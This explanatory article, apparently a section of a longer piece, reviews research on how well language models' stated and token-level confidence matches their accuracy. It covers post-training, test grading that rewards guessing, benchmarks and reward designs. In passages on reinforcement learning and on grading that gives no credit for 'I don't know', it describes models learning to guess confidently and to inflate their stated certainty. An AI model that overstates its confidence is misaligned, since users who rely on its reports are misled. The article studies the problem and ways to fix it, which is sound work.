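The model calculates token probabilities directly. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen letter serves as the confidence. For a longer answer, the tester multiplies the token probabilities to get the probability of that exact wording. If every token in a 40-token solution has a probability of 98%, the whole solution has a probability of only 45%, even if almost every other wording the model might produce leads to the same result. Averaging the token probabilities gives 98%, but that isn't the probability of being right either.

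A tester can also ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses its words, and measure how closely the answers agree in meaning. This takes several times as much computation, and the answers will agree perfectly if the model makes the same mistake every time.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities. But the model generates that percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, and models tend to favor round numbers, as people do. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

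*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on a Llama model with three billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but 65.1% of its answers were right. The stated percentages hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.548, while token probabilities reached 0.838. On trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.700 for stated percentages, 0.793 for agreement and 0.841 for token probabilities. The trivia comparisons are rough because the model's accuracy ranged from 50% to 61% between methods. Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled the token probabilities across the test set and measured agreement by similarity of meaning, so neither score is a probability of being right.

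Token probabilities can become useless as a measure of a model's uncertainty when the model reasons before answering. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written that the answer must be C, it gives the letter C a probability close to 1, even if its reasoning was weak.

### What pretraining and later training reward

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, using log loss. It usually goes through most of that text only once or a few times, which is more like Carrell and colleagues' run with fresh pictures, which ended well calibrated, than their run with a hundred passes through the same pictures. Text copied across many websites is an exception because it can appear many times in the training data.

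Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations and then apply reinforcement learning. In this step, the model produces answers, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. The reward may come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

Rewarding right answers can make token probabilities overconfident without any overfitting. Suppose the evidence available to a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If the model answers A with probability $p$ and earns 1 for a right answer, its expected reward is

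$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

This is highest at $p = 1$, so training pushes the probability of A towards 100%, and repeated answers towards perfect agreement. The weather service created the same incentive by paying its forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened. More training questions wouldn't remove this incentive, because the formula already describes the average over all questions. Developers often limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting point, which weakens the effect.

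### Calibration before and after post-training

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effect of post-training on six models with downloadable weights. They used MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects, and measured confidence by the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters. They ran the post-trained models with and without the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's messages from the assistant's, to check whether the conversational format alone caused any difference.

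| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
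| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. It raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the chat template added another 2.7.

The researchers also asked the models how confident they were in each of the four options, one at a time. They measured confidence by the probability of the word "true" when the model was asked whether the option was correct, by a percentage, and by a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The post-trained versions still had a higher ECE than the base versions on all three measures.

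Each pair of models shares the same pretraining, so the extra error must come from post-training, but the comparison can't show which part of post-training is responsible. Fine-tuning on example conversations may go through the same data several times, which can cause overfitting, while reinforcement learning uses a different objective. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models tend to give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right. Training a model with such a reward model would teach it to sound confident.

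### Do models trust their own answers more?

In another experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Averaged over the six models, confidence was higher for the assistant's answers by 15.8 points when measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 points when measured by percentages and 26.8 points when measured by phrases. Stated percentages were 35.4 points higher in the larger Qwen3 model but only 1.5 points higher in the larger Llama. In GPT-5.2, a commercial model, they were 11.2 points higher.

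Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% for the assistant's answers, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% for the user's answers.

The researchers supplied these answers instead of letting the models choose them. They inserted all four options, including ones a model would have rejected, so the experiment measures trust in an answer that appears to be the model's own. The wording may also account for some of the difference, because when the researchers asked for percentages, they wrote "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

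One proposed approach is to show a model its own answer as if the user had written it. This requires no retraining, and on MMLU it reduced expected calibration error by between 9.8 and 26.1 points on average, depending on the method. But anything that lowers confidence will improve the calibration of an overconfident model, and the same approach could worsen the calibration of a model that is already too cautious.

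### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of marking tests rewards confident guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions. If it guesses every time, it scores about 100 points and gives about 900 wrong answers, whereas it would score zero by admitting that it doesn't know. Developers who choose models by test score will therefore keep the one that guesses.

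Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then scores $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$ on average, which is above zero only if $p$ is above 75%. A model that accurately estimates its chance of being right therefore scores best by answering when that chance is above the threshold and declining when it is below.

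The argument explains why models guess, but only partly explains why they claim to be sure. When answers are marked only right or wrong, a guess scores the same whether the model states 10% or 95% confidence. This marking rewards neither honest nor inflated confidence, so inflated percentages must have another cause, such as people's preference for assured answers or the confident tone of the model's training text.

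### Hard questions, easy questions and LifeEval

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on a range of tasks. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on tasks such as logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

A model would show this pattern of overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones if its confidence changed too little with difficulty. For example, a model that always stated 80% confidence would be overconfident by 30 points on a test where it got 50% right, and underconfident by 15 points on one where it got 95% right. Psychologists have found the same hard–easy effect in people.

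Ordinary tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which they could vary difficulty alone. The prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death, then gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers can calculate the true probability for any guess from US life tables, without waiting for outcomes or grouping answers into bins to measure how often they are right.

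For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Reasoning models did much better than ordinary chat models:

| LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
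| Correlation between stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Points of overconfidence added per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

In the last row, a value of 1 means confidence did not fall at all as the questions got harder. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from 2024, scored 0.996.

LifeEval mainly tests aleatoric uncertainty, because nobody can tell from sex and age when a particular person will die. A model that does well on it can estimate the odds of a random event, but may still assign high confidence to wrong answers on factual questions.

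### Newer models on private and very hard questions

For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private to prevent contamination. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen commercial models from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question three times and stated a confidence each time.

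Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, but scored 0.121 with high effort. A human volunteer scored 0.105, but a result from one person with internet access and a minute per question can't be generalized to people as a whole.

Five models had Brier scores higher (worse) than 0.1875, the score someone would get by picking answers at random and always stating 25% confidence. This is a harsh comparison, because a model can be more accurate than the random guesser and just as well calibrated, yet score worse. For example, a model that got half the questions right and always stated 50% would be perfectly calibrated and twice as accurate, but its score would be 0.25. A score above 0.25 is a clearer sign of a problem, because a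 model could get 0.25 by stating 50% every time, regardless of how many questions it got right.

The latest published calibration errors come from Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very difficult questions from subject experts. In late November 2026, the most accurate model got 54.8% right and had a calibration error of 39%. The next two got 46.5% and 46.4% right, but had calibration errors of 20% and 51%. When the test came out in early 2025, models typically got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80%. These calibration errors are root mean squares of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so they aren't directly comparable with ECE.

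Whether Claude Opus 4.6 is overconfident depends heavily on the questions. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists calibration errors of 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 67% for Kimi K2.5. But Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

Part of the high error on Humanity's Last Exam comes from how its makers chose the questions. Scale Labs explains that human reviewers considered a question only after several leading models had failed to answer it correctly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On a test of only those 200, its accuracy would be zero and it would appear overconfident by 80 points. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they probably share some of the older models' mistakes. Errors in the answer key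 also add to the measured error. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

Both models answered the same questions with the same accuracy, so neither problem explains why one had an error of 20% and the other 51%. The difference must come from the models themselves or from how they express uncertainty as a percentage.

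### Rewarding accurate confidence

If a right-or-wrong reward ignores stated confidence, developers can include confidence in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this by subtracting a Brier score:

$$\text{reward} = c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

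$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The best confidence to state is $q = p$, which yields an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Log loss would not work here, although it is also a proper score. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would receive 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero stated confidence would receive exactly 0, so the model would get a higher reward for answering wrongly on purpose. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty has an upper limit.

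Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. On new HotpotQA questions, the model trained with the ordinary reward had an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37. It probably gave nearly 100% confidence for every answer, since its ECE equaled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50. The model trained with the Brier term had an accuracy of 62.1% and an ECE of 0.03.

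Two later studies changed the reward again. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state a second percentage for its confidence in its reasoning. It penalises high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and any difference between the two percentages when the answer is right. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the model for matching a calibrated estimate of uncertainty derived from entropy. The table gives the ECE of each method on tasks unlike those used in training.

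| Experiment | Before training | Right answers only | With Brier term | Later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, trained on HotpotQA | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | – |
| Damani and colleagues, trained on maths | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 | – |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on maths | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, trained on maths | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained on factual questions | 0.322 | – | 0.333 | 0.032 |

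The Brier term roughly halved ECE on unfamiliar tasks in the first three rows and cut it by a third in the fourth. In the last row, where the unfamiliar task was GSM8K, it didn't reduce ECE, although it did improve the ordering of answers, raising AUROC from 0.54 to 0.67. The entropy method's ECE of 0.032 is the lowest in the table, but it comes from a single unfamiliar task.

Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5-7B had a lower ECE on unfamiliar tasks, but its AUROC on them was only 0.54, and its Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% every time. Its confidence had fallen overall but barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Qwen3-8B did better, with an AUROC of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.23.

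The extra penalties in this method also encourage underconfidence. When both penalties have a weight of 1, a model whose answer has a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 40%, so the reward is no longer proper. This underconfidence may account for some of the improvement on unfamiliar tasks, but it would do harm on easy questions.

### Overfitting, the reward and the way of asking

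Overfitting affects language models. Ruan and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama became more overconfident between its third and tenth training pass over the same problems, while its accuracy hardly changed.

The evidence is less clear for the ordering of answers by confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* fine-tuned six models on translation, question answering and maths, and tested twelve confidence scores on each. Fine-tuning made the ordering worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. Between the first epoch and the last, the ordering got worse in 110 combinations, but only two of those declines were statistically significant. It could still drop sharply from one epoch to the next, but it didn't decline steadily, as it would if overfitting were growing. Training stopped early in these runs, which would have limited overfitting. A measure of ordering also can't detect confidence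 that is too high everywhere.

Damani and colleagues tested both models trained with reinforcement learning, with and without an instruction to analyse their uncertainty before stating their confidence. This separates the effect of the training reward from the effect of the prompt.

| Reward in training | Analysis before stating confidence | ECE, new HotpotQA questions | ECE, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
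| Right answers only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right answers only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| With Brier term | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| With Brier term | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On new HotpotQA questions, changing the reward lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 28 to 31 points, and adding the analysis lowered it by 3 to 6. Both models trained on the same questions and had a similar opportunity to overfit, yet the one rewarded for honest confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on new questions of the same kind. The lack of that reward therefore explains most of the other model's calibration error on these questions.

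In other cases, how the model is asked matters more. Moving an answer from the user's message to the assistant's changed GPT-5.2's stated confidence by 11 points. The model's weights stayed the same, so overfitting can't explain the shift.

Even with the better reward and the analysis, ECE rose from 0.03 on new HotpotQA questions to 0.21 on the other tasks. The model had learned how often it was right on HotpotQA questions, but much of that did not apply to the other tasks.
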